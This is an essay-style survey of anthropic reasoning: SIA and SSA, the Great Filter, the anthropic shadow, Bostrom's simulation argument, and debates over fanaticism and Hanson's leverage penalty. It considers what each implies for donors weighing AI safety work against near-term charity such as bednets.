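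On this account, the sky is quiet because the nearest loud civilisation has not yet come into view, and we have no special reason to expect failure ahead. An AI that takes over and expands remains a real possibility, and some of the loud civilisations could be such AIs. The model may still lower the stakes. If other civilisations would eventually take 90% of the space we could otherwise settle, our extinction would destroy only a tenth as much future value as longtermists suppose. A reduction of that size would hardly affect a donor's choice between AI safety and bednets.

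Most of this reasoning assumes that we would notice an expanding civilisation. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the silence is evidence only against civilisations that harvest energy on the scale of whole galaxies. Machines might spread while leaving much fainter traces, which we would be more likely to find by looking for artefacts, for example in images of the Moon. If so, an AI that replaced its makers could be compatible with an empty-looking sky. There would still be a limit on how common such machines could be, and an AI that consumed every star it reached would still be easy to see.

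### Whether our evolution shows that AI is feasible

Our existence may also be evidence about how hard intelligence is to build. David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too, probably before long. The obvious objection is a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the people on that planet would find that evolution had succeeded.

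Shulman and Bostrom compared that hypothesis, which they call Hard Intelligence, with the hypothesis that most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. The second hypothesis implies 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA multiplies its odds relative to Hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Almost no evidence from biology could outweigh that, so the presumptuous philosopher objection applies here too.

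SSA gives no such boost. If the reference class contains only beings with human-level intelligence, all of them come from planets where it evolved, so its appearance on Earth is no evidence about the odds. But under SSA we can still learn from developments that our existence did not require. If we thought echolocation might appear on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it here would favour the higher figure by 100 to 1.

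Shulman and Bostrom found two kinds of evidence that survive the selection effect. The first is that complex learning, memory and tool use evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. This makes it less likely that the path from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal required great luck. But that wormlike ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once on Earth and may have been very hard to evolve. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented this by taking the niche first.

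The second kind of evidence is timing. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ, so if there were many hard steps, most planets that produced intelligence would do so just before they became uninhabitable. Intelligence appeared on Earth after about 4.5 billion years, with perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, about 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would do so as early as Earth did, and with 20 steps only about 1% would. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. The model also implies that at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

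Shulman and Bostrom concluded that SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence is not exceedingly hard to evolve, while SSA gives it perhaps moderate support. Even so, copying evolution directly looked hopeless. They estimated that rerunning a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer managed 10¹⁶. Shortcuts could reduce this by an unknown number of orders of magnitude, but if evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, engineers might have to rerun it for many planets to get one success. The correction for selection effects therefore matters to any forecast that uses evolution as an upper limit on the computing power needed for human-level AI. Ajeya Cotra later used evolution this way in her forecast of AI timelines, and most such forecasts ignored the selection effect.

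If the selection effect had invalidated the evolutionary argument, funders would have lost one reason to expect human-level AI this century, and so one reason for urgency. That loss would have mattered more in 2012 than it would now, because engineers have since built AI systems whose abilities they can measure directly. This evidence does not depend on how likely human intelligence was to evolve.

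SIA's implications for AI change direction as we add considerations, as in one of Bostrom's deliberation ladders. SIA first favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily, which suggests that AI is feasible. Once we add that we see no sign of alien civilisations, it favours a late filter, which counts against AI that can cross interstellar space. Shulman and Bostrom then add that simulated people with our experiences could vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, and that SIA would turn even a small credence in such simulations into near-certainty. That favours advanced AI again, because AI would make it easier to run simulations on a vast scale.

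The same step undermines Grace's argument, as *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues. Suppose the one civilisation that spreads in each column of the table goes on to simulate a million civilisations at our stage. The early filter then gives 1,000,001 civilisations that look like ours from the inside, and the late filter gives 1,001,000. The odds for the late filter fall from 1,000:1 to almost even. People who accept SIA therefore have to decide what they think about simulations before they can draw any lesson from the filter.

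### The anthropic shadow

A different selection effect concerns the historical record of disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that we systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented us from existing, such as large asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby supernovae. This is because nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that permanently wiped out life on their planet. They called this set of unobservable histories the anthropic shadow.

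In the paper's main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Among 1,000 such planets, the volcano would erupt on 500 in one period, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would then be alive on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or one in 11, would have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors see.

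Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their estimates by 5.5. Their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because frequent eruptions would probably have killed them. He argues that this evidence exactly cancels the increase.

Suppose a record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which humanity survived. If the chance of an eruption in each period is *p*, the probability of this record is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ multiplied by the 10% chance of surviving the eruption. That 10% is the same for every value of *p*, so it cancels when we compare them. The record then supports a rate of one in 11 about 72 times as strongly as one in two. The survivors should believe the frequency they see, just as they would with a coin. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online post, also rejected the correction,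 though its author was extremely uncertain.

Thomas supports this with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and studies Earth's geology. Jill would still exist if a supervolcano had killed everyone on Earth, so no shadow affects her and she can trust the observed frequency of eruptions. But Jack knows the same facts about both planets as she does. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt.

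His argument relies on the principle that in normal situations we should match our expectations to the known chances, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. He expects some people to dispute this, and someone who applies SSA to a universe with many Earth-like planets could reject it. If the reference class contains only people who live after 11 periods, then under SSA the evidence favors the rate at which the largest share of them see one eruption in their past. At a rate of one in two, few planets last that long, but those that do have had one eruption on average, so the record fits that rate best and the shadow returns. SIA removes it by giving extra weight to rates at which more planets survive.

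Even if the shadow is real, it would do little to change the priority of AI. Thomas considers an earlier estimate of natural extinction risk, based on the fact that our species has lasted about 200,000 years. That fact supports an annual risk of one in 100 million over one of seven in 100,000 by a factor of a million. The lower figure is equivalent to one in a million per century. The shadow would have to hide a thousandfold error, far more than a factor of 5.5, to raise it to the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume for AI. In the extreme case, where a type of disaster would certainly have killed everyone, Ćirković and colleagues think the historical record deserves no confidence. A funder would then have to rely on physics and astronomy.

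The shadow could matter more for hazards we might set off ourselves. *A Pin and a Balloon* argues that, if the shadow is real, we are more likely to live in a world where a catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could trigger it. Its main example is runaway global warming. A funder who accepted this argument would therefore have a stronger case for caution about the climate, but no new reason to work on AI.

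*Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* applies the anthropic shadow to the future, although there is no record of past AI catastrophes for it to distort. If advanced AI would kill everyone, then anyone alive far in the future must live in a world where something delayed it. The paper therefore predicts a disaster by the early 2030s that falls short of extinction but sets AI back by years or decades. The two most likely forms are an act of AI-linked bioterrorism that leads to a global taboo on the technology, and a war between the United States and China that wrecks the supply of computer chips.

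People in 2026 exist whether or not a later disaster delays AI, so our existence is no evidence that one will. If the reference class is all humans, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) even lowers the probability of a delay that saves humanity, as it does for any other future with many people.

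## What the simulation argument shows

The simulation argument asks what we should believe about ourselves if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people at our stage. Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, stated it in terms of ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of people like us that a more advanced civilisation runs in enough detail for those people to be conscious. He argued that at least one of three claims is true:

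1. Almost no civilisations at our stage reach technological maturity, when they could run huge numbers of ancestor simulations.
2. Almost no mature civilisations choose to run many of them.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, so we almost certainly do too.

Bostrom's argument rules out the common assumption that civilisations like ours often mature and run simulations, yet we are not in one. He did not conclude that we live in a simulation.

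### The premises and the formula

Bostrom's argument assumes that a mind does not need a biological brain. It requires only a weak version of this assumption, that a computer reproducing a human brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would be conscious.

Bostrom also assumes that mature civilisations would have spare computing power. He estimates that simulating one brain takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that simulating the whole mental history of humanity takes 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations in total. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers already understand, could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Even at the higher estimate, it could simulate that history a million times in one second.

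The simulations would need little computing power because the simulators would take shortcuts. They could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, represent distant stars crudely, and fill in microscopic detail elsewhere only when somebody looks through a microscope. If anyone noticed a mistake, they could edit that person's memory or rewind the simulation a few seconds and run it again.

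The formula uses three quantities:

- *f*ₚ is the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach maturity.
- *f*ᵢ is the fraction of mature civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations.
- *N* is the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs.

The fraction of people with our kind of experiences who live in simulations is then

*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* ÷ (*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* + 1).

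Suppose 1% of civilisations reach maturity, and 1% of those run simulations of histories like ours, a million each. Out of 10,000 civilisations, 100 mature and one runs simulations. That makes a million simulated histories and 10,000 original ones, so about 99% of people with experiences like ours are simulated.

In the simulation argument, "almost no civilisations" has to mean extraordinarily few. If each interested civilisation ran a million simulations, half of all people with experiences like ours would be simulated even if only one civilisation in a million both matured and took an interest. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run that many simulations in one second. If each interested civilisation used one such computer for a year, the simulated share would fall to half only if about one civilisation in 30 trillion both matured and took an interest.

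The formula wrongly assumes that civilisations that run simulations had early populations about as large as those that don't, a flaw Bostrom and Kulczycki tried to patch in 2011. Carlsmith imagines two civilisations, one with ten early people, which runs 1,000 simulations of ten people each, and one with a billion early people, which runs none. The formula implies that nearly everyone is simulated, but only about one person in 100,000 is. The difference in population has to be large to matter, though. In the example with 10,000 civilisations, those that run no simulations would need about 100 times as many early people, on average, as the one that does, just to bring the simulated fraction down to half.

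### From a fraction to a credence

If 99% of people like us are simulated, it may seem obvious that we should be 99% confident that we are. Bostrom spells out this step and calls it the bland indifference principle. If a fraction *x* of people with our kind of experiences are simulated, and nothing about our own experiences suggests which group we are in, our confidence that we are simulated should be *x*. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. Someone who knows that 30% of the population carries it, and has not been tested, should be 30% confident of carrying it.

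In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) answers the common objection that we cannot be in a simulation because the simulations lie in our future. He agrees that we could belong to an early, unsimulated generation, but simulated people would have the same reason to think so. If everyone guessed that they lived in an early generation, almost everyone would be wrong.

Bostrom's principle is weaker than SSA. It applies only when we don't know which group we belong to, whereas the doomsday argument applies SSA to us even though we know roughly when we live. So someone who rejects the doomsday argument because they reject SSA still has to deal with the simulation argument.

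### If we are simulated, can we trust the evidence?

Bostrom's estimates of computing power come from physics and engineering as we observe them. But if we live in a simulation, the computers running it are in an outside world we have never seen. So anyone who concludes from the argument that they are simulated would seem to lose their reason for accepting it.

Birch (2013) raises a related objection in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, that Bostrom trusts our evidence about the limits of computation while doubting our evidence about our own physical make-up. Carlsmith uses stars to illustrate the problem. Bostrom's low-compute simulations would contain fake stars, so someone who knows that the stars are real has strong evidence of not being in one. Most people are more confident that the stars are real than they are about the speed of a planet-sized computer.

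Bostrom replies that if we live in a simulation, then one of his three claims, that we are simulated, is true. If we don't, our evidence about computing is sound, and the original reasoning shows that at least one of the three claims is probably true. This defends his conclusion that at least one of the claims is true, but it gives no reason to think that we are simulated.

Carlsmith avoids both objections by dropping the premise about computing power. He calls arguments that rely on that premise Type 1 and prefers a Type 2 argument, which only restricts how we may combine our beliefs. If we have some credence that almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, nearly all of that credence must go to worlds where we are simulated too. For example, someone with a 20% credence that simulated people with such experiences outnumber unsimulated ones by 999,999 to one can have a credence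 of at most one in five million that this is true and that they are unsimulated. Someone who distrusts the evidence about computing can lower the 20%, but the restriction still applies to whatever credence remains.

The simulation argument works only if our particular experiences are not much more likely to belong to an unsimulated person than to a simulated one. Someone might object that no ancestor simulation would reproduce the exact books on their shelf. Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment in which you are a scientist about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people. Each will have exactly the experiences you are having now, but their buttons will do nothing. He thinks it would be hard to feel sure that you were the original.

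Suppose the machine cannot copy the random speckles of light in your visual field, so each simulated person sees different ones. Your speckles don't prove that you are the original, because every simulated person could reason the same way about theirs. If you then found a note saying that a student had fixed the machine so that it copies the speckles too, it would be strange to become much less confident that you were the original. Carlsmith thinks the books are like the speckles.

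Some philosophers would still object that a person who really sees the stars has better evidence than a simulated person with the same experience. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, but he doubts it helps much. If you learned that aliens had put most human brains in vats, you should become less sure that yours was still in your head, even if you previously had good evidence that it was.

The argument also applies to stranger cases. Suppose our government will simulate a billion civilisations, all of squid people. Although we aren't squid people, Carlsmith's best guess is that we couldn't be confident that we aren't simulated, because another species might have simulated us and led us to expect that we would simulate squid people. He finds this counterintuitive and would like a reason to treat the case differently, but he hasn't found one. This is some reason to doubt the argument in more ordinary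 cases too.

### Thomas's argument for near-certainty

The restriction rules out one combination of beliefs but doesn't determine which beliefs should replace it. Carlsmith starts with a person who is sure they aren't simulated but thinks there is a 20% chance that most people like us are. He describes several ways to revise these beliefs, with rough figures for illustration.

| Revision | Credence that we are simulated | Credence that most people like us are simulated |
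|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | 20% |
| Accept that we would be among the simulated | 20% | 20% |
| Decide that such simulations are rare | about 0% | about 0% |
| Allow that simulated people may be wrong about computing | 36% | 16% |
| Keep the original forecast for an unsimulated civilisation | about 100% | about 100% |

Carlsmith thinks it would be dogmatic to decide that simulations are rare just to avoid the conclusion. He compares this to deciding that the scientist's button must be about to malfunction.

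The last row comes from *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2024). Thomas first supposes that we are unsimulated. Our evidence about physics and computing would then describe the unsimulated world, so the worry about untrustworthy evidence doesn't arise. He then asks how many simulated people like us we should expect for each unsimulated one, and proves that the odds of our being simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio.

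Suppose an unsimulated civilisation has a 99% chance of running no simulations and a 1% chance of running enough to create a billion simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then ten million to one. By the indifference principle, if the actual ratio is a billion to one, we are a billion times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated. If we are unsimulated, there is a 1% chance that the ratio is that high, so overall we are at least ten million times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated. We should then be almost certain that we are simulated, even though an unsimulated civilisation would probably never run a simulation.

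The result depends on which people count as like us. Thomas counts people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. Harris, in *Summary: Simulation expectation*, points out that simulators would have little reason to run more than ten billion years of mostly lifeless history. So if "like us" means living in a universe that is really that old, the expected ratio may be low. If it means living in a universe that only looks that old, the ratio stays high, but we may have left out evidence that we are unsimulated. Thomas's argument is strongest if our evidence consists only of how things appear to us.

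Carlsmith accepts the arithmetic but thinks we can reject the 1%. He imagines a world where simulations look impossibly expensive, the government has permanently banned them, and an asteroid will probably kill everyone. Expert forecasters still give a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will survive and run a billion billion ancestor simulations. The expected ratio is then about a billion simulations to one real history, so Thomas's reasoning implies that the people in this world are almost certainly simulated.

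Carlsmith replies that the forecasters ignored the simulation argument when they made their estimate. Someone who takes the argument into account can move almost all of the 1% in the earlier example to the hypothesis that we are simulated and leave the 99% alone. They then have a credence of about 1% that we are simulated, and they believe that if we are not, our descendants will almost certainly never run many simulations.

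### Why SIA strengthens the argument

The choice between SSA and SIA can settle this disagreement. Suppose there are two possible worlds. The first has a prior probability of 99% and contains no simulations. The second has a prior probability of 1% and contains a billion simulated people like us for each unsimulated one. If the reference class contains only people like us, SSA leaves these probabilities unchanged, so we are about 1% likely to be simulated, which is Carlsmith's result.

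Under SIA, if the number of people with our evidence rises in proportion to the number of people like us, the second world becomes about a billion times as probable relative to the first. The odds are then about ten million to one in favor of our being simulated, which is Thomas's result. Even if the second world had a prior probability of only one in a million, SIA would raise its odds to about 1,000 to one. Someone who accepts SIA therefore can't avoid the conclusion just by thinking simulations are improbable.

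Carlsmith prefers SIA but leaves open how confident we should be that we are simulated. Infinite worlds make SIA hard to apply, and they also cause a problem for Bostrom's formula, because the simulated fraction of an infinite population is undefined. Bostrom suggests instead taking the fraction within a region of space and time as the region grows, but Carlsmith thinks this method also has serious problems.

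SSA can also count against simulations if the reference class is wider. Carlsmith notes that a mature civilisation would plausibly have more citizens than simulated people. If those citizens belong to our reference class, finding ourselves either simulated or so early in history would be surprising, so SSA lowers the probability of worlds with such civilisations.

### Objections from cost and from caution

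A 2025 paper by the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that astrophysical limits make it "(nearly) impossible" that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that such objections assume a simulation would have to be comprehensive. Even if comprehensive simulations were possible, the same computing power could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones, so we would be much more likely to live in one of those. He gives a similar answer to a 2017 result about quantum systems that ordinary computers cannot simulate efficiently. He says simulators could use quantum computers, or use AI to produce good enough appearances.

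Bostrom's reply doesn't work against an objection showing that even simplified simulations would need too much computing power. But if his estimate of the computation needed were a trillion times too low, one planet-sized computer could still simulate all of human history in under two weeks.

The limits of our own physics might also not apply to a world outside ours. They do apply to our descendants if we are unsimulated, but on Thomas's reasoning even strong evidence that physics rules out ancestor simulations might not be enough. In the earlier example, a 99.9% chance that they are physically impossible would lower the expected ratio only from ten million to ten thousand.

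*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that mature civilisations would be able to run ancestor simulations, but that very few would, because they would be afraid to. Simulated people might create simulations of their own, whose inhabitants might do the same, and each new layer would use more of the unsimulated world's computing power. That power is finite, so at some point a simulation would fail, or someone at a lower level would shut it down to protect themselves. A civilisation that doesn't know whether it is simulated therefore risks its own existence by running simulations. The article builds on Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*.

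This caution would have to be almost universal. If 1% of civilisations mature and each interested one runs a million simulations, caution would have to deter 99.99% of mature civilisations for only half of all civilisations to be simulated. The article replies that any civilisation that lasts long enough to mature has probably learned to take threats to its existence seriously. But if nearly all of them held back, simulations would be rare, and a civilisation could conclude that it was probably unsimulated and had little to fear from running some. Greene also emphasises that such caution would be unstable.

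### Published credences

Different authors report different figures for Bostrom's own credence. In the 2003 paper, he suggested dividing credence "roughly evenly" between the three claims, which Thomas reads as about one third for the claim that most people like us are simulated. Carlsmith quotes a 2008 FAQ in which Bostrom put the probability that we are simulated in the "20%-region, perhaps, maybe". *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* also reports 20%, but cites a 2005 article. In the 2025 version of the FAQ, Bostrom says only that he would assign a "substantial probability" and that he tends to avoid specific numbers partly because they could suggest false precision. So neither one third nor 20% can safely be given as his current view.

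According to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, David Chalmers suggested in his 2022 book *Reality+* that the probability that we are in a simulation is roughly 25%, far below the near-certainty that Thomas argues for. In a reply to three commentators on the book, Chalmers (2024) restates his view that we can't know we are not in a simulation, which is compatible with thinking that we are very unlikely to be in one.

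### What the argument implies about AI

Advanced AI could help make any of Bostrom's three claims true. If it usually destroys civilisations or sends them into permanent decline, few will reach technological maturity. But an AI that killed its makers might reach it instead and simulate people like them, so AI takeovers alone would not guarantee that simulations are rare.

If mature civilisations almost never run ancestor simulations, Bostrom thinks they must be very different from ours. They would contain virtually no wealthy, independent individuals who have a full range of human desires and are free to act on them. AI could bring this about by enforcing a ban on such simulations or changing what people want.

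Bostrom also describes evidence that would favour some of the claims over others. If humanity neared technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, the claim that almost all civilisations fail to mature would become less likely, and the other two more likely. Evidence that practically every advanced civilisation destroys itself would have the opposite effect.

In 2003 Bostrom went further and wrote that if we ran ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation. Thomas denies that this follows. As Harris explains, most simulations probably don't contain simulations of their own, so learning that a laboratory was running billions of simulations could make it less likely that we are simulated.

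Unlike the doomsday argument, the simulation argument does not make large populations improbable as such. An unsimulated humanity could survive the arrival of advanced AI and fill the galaxy with people, as long as it hardly ever simulated people at our stage. An unsimulated civilisation has least reason to expect that it will survive advanced AI and then run a great many ancestor simulations, because almost everyone who seems to be heading for that future would already be living in a simulation.

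## Whether to act as if we are not simulated

*Why Now?* (Tallinn, 2012) argues that people who think they are probably simulated should keep behaving as if they lived in the physical universe. It uses the example of a man who thinks he is Napoleon and knows that almost everyone else who thinks so is in a mental hospital. He should still act like Napoleon, because if he is right, a great deal depends on what he does. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) attributes this remark to Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major supporter of the same institute. If this reasoning works, someone who accepts the simulation argument can carry on working on AI risk as before.

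### Weighting each case by its stakes

Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that you are not simulated. You can do something for the far future, such as research on controlling superintelligence, which is worth a billion units if you are not simulated and nothing if you are. Or you can help people now, which is worth one unit either way.

| | Unsimulated (1%) | Simulated (99%) | Expected value |
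|---|---|---|---|
| Far-future action | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 10,000,000 |
| Near-term action | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The far-future action is 99% likely to achieve nothing, but it has 10 million times the expected value of the near-term action. The near-term action is better only if the chance that we are unsimulated is below one in a billion. In Thomas's example, the odds are ten million to one that we are simulated, and the far-future action still has 100 times the expected value.

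On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, whether to act as if we are not simulated depends on the size of the future. With their main estimate of that size, $100 given to AI safety beats $100 of bednets unless the chance that we are not simulated is below one in 40 trillion. With their lowest estimate, the threshold is one in 4,000. A donor who used the lowest estimate and accepted Thomas's odds would have to switch to bednets, which would make the simulation argument a crucial consideration.

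The 1% matters here only because near-term help also has value in a simulation. If such help were worthless there, perhaps because the simulation was about to end or nobody else in it was conscious, the 1% would multiply both values and would not change which was larger. You could then plan as if you were not simulated, however unlikely that was, since nothing you did in a simulation would matter.

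People have challenged the calculation's assumptions that a small probability of a huge payoff can outweigh a certain good and that the 1% stays fixed however large the payoff becomes.

### The dispute over fanaticism

A 1% credence in being unsimulated is not tiny, but it multiplies an already small chance of preventing a catastrophe. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, it lowers that chance for a $100 donation from one in a trillion to one in 100 trillion. A donor who refuses to act on such probabilities had reason to refuse before hearing about simulations. The simulation argument could make more difference to a funder with a billion dollars, whose chance falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million, or to about one in a trillion at Thomas's odds.

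*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for fanaticism, the view that a chance of success, however small, is better than a sure good if the possible payoff is large enough. In its main example, you can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or on research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible.

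Wilkinson's own intuition is strongly against funding the research, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. He cites an experiment in which jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued that nobody can work with perfectly precise probabilities, so we must be allowed to treat a small enough probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance should then apply to the cut-off. If we may ignore anything below some probability *e*, we may also ignore anything below 2*e*, then 3*e*, and eventually everything.

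Another objection, from Bradley Monton, is that maximising expected value works well only over many repetitions, and each of us has one short life. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so their long shots can average out. This answer is weaker when the uncertainty is about simulation, because if Earth is simulated, every far-future project on it fails together, however many people contribute. The gambles would average out only across many civilisations, some simulated and some not. Wilkinson thinks the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, but a funder might reasonably want more assurance than that.

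The main positive argument for fanaticism reaches a long shot through small steps. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas (2023), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. (Thomas also argues that we are almost certainly simulated.) The devil offers to swap your ticket for one that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

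Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to say one of three strange things:

- A reckless theory approves of the whole series of swaps, which is roughly what Wilkinson means by fanaticism.
- A timid theory says that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- A non-transitive theory says that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

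Timid theories have odd consequences. They can make the best choice depend on events in distant places and times that nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt in Wilkinson's version. They also tend to require extreme risk aversion.

Reckless theories are no easier to accept, and one of their problems undermines the Napoleon reply. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, under these theories, any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite one. Someone who sets aside the 99% case because the stakes are higher in the 1% case must also consider much less likely cases with even higher stakes, some of which may involve simulators with unlimited resources. Anyone who applies the reply consistently may therefore not keep their original plans.

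It is also hard to avoid recklessness just by being fairly sure that it is wrong. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we handle uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes us reckless.

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) is not convinced by the arguments against timidity. One of them relies on Separability, the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when we add the same distant galaxy to both. Russell shows that this principle, though it sounds hard to deny, leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters.

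He describes a lottery, W, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss creates two happy lives, on the second four, on the third eight, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one fewer life in every outcome, so W is better than either. By Separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there.

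Russell then links the lotteries with one extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y still have the right probabilities, but together they always create twice as many lives as W. So two copies of W can't be better than X and Y together after all.

This removes one argument for fanaticism but doesn't show that fanaticism is false. Russell finds that restricted versions of the same principles can still support it, and that every consistent view is "very strange". He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

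*Exceeding Expectations* (2018), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, takes a middle position that may suit a funder better. It requires us to choose one option over another only if the first is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. We also have to include our uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains. The greater that uncertainty, the smaller the probabilities on which we must act. If the scale of the uncertainty is a billion times the size of the good we could secure for certain, the threshold is typically around one in a billion. Below the threshold, we are not required to gamble on a larger good, whatever its size. On this view, a person with a 1% credence in being unsimulated might have to choose the far-future action, while at a much lower credence it could become optional.

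### Hanson's leverage penalty

The other assumption was that the 1% stays fixed as the payoff grows. Robin Hanson questioned this while discussing Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed in 2007. In it, a stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to use powers from outside our universe to save an enormous number of people. However much you doubt him, he can promise to save enough people to make paying look worthwhile.

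Hanson suggested that the larger the number of people at stake, the less likely it is that any random person can affect them all. If a few people control the fate of *N* people, they are a few in a population of at least *N*, so the chance that you are one of them is at most roughly proportional to 1/*N*. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. Because the probability falls as fast as the payoff grows, the stranger can't win by naming a larger number.

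Applied to the earlier table, the penalty stops a larger future from raising the expected value of the far-future action. If that action would be worth a trillion units rather than a billion, the chance of really having that much influence falls from 1% to 0.001%, so the expected value stays at 10 million. The far-future action is still far better than the near-term one on these numbers.

Tomasik thinks the simulation argument produces much the same effect without a special rule. A civilisation with more computing power can support more people, but it can also run more simulations of people like us. If it uses a constant share of its computing power for these simulations, the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people like us grows in proportion to the size of the future. Once the simulated people greatly outnumber the others, doubling the size of the future roughly halves the chance of being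 unsimulated.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal’s Muggle*, objects that a leverage penalty could prevent us from learning that we have great influence. In his story, the stranger offers to save a googolplex of people (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). You give his claim a probability of one in a googolplex and refuse. The stranger then tears open the sky to show that his powers are real. You still have to refuse, because no human could take in enough evidence to overcome such a low starting probability. A few days later, a colleague discovers an elegant theory that fits all the data on dark energy. You have to reject this too, because it implies that our descendants could number a googolplex and that we could affect whether they exist.

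The objection has much less force for futures that fit inside the universe we observe. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies we can reach could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the 100 billion humans who have lived so far are responsible for whether this happens. The penalty gives our position a starting probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Looking around a room on Earth is therefore enough, provided that almost nobody else in the universe has experiences like these.

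The simulation argument gives us a reason to doubt that condition. If 10²⁰ simulated people see the same room for every unsimulated person who does, we cannot tell which we are by looking around. Yudkowsky accepts that this would dilute our probable influence, but says it might still be large, since on his figures dividing 10⁸⁰ centuries of life by 10²⁰ leaves 10⁶⁰. He thinks the penalty has little to do with whether we are simulated, because it doesn't make us believe that such simulations exist. Tomasik replies that the two ideas have similar effects, even if they are separate in principle.

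Despite his objection, Yudkowsky ended up favouring a leverage penalty together with a penalty for complicated hypotheses, because he couldn't find a better way to stop expected values from growing without limit. He also noticed that someone who applies the penalty can still respond to evidence. If the hole in the sky makes the stranger's claim a billion times more probable, paying him saves about a billion lives in expectation, whatever number he named. But Yudkowsky was uneasy that this person would hand over the money while almost certain that it would achieve nothing.

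The online post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* also recommends giving huge payoffs very low starting probabilities. It describes this as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger, given Beckstead and Thomas's results, but says we might still have to take some long shots. For a funder deciding about AI, this penalty makes the number of future lives matter less and the proportion of people like us who are simulated matter more.

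### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

The arguments so far start from a credence about whether we are among the simulated people. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to work out what to do without such a credence. In his theory, an agent uses only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds to choose the policy that would have the best results if all its copies followed it.

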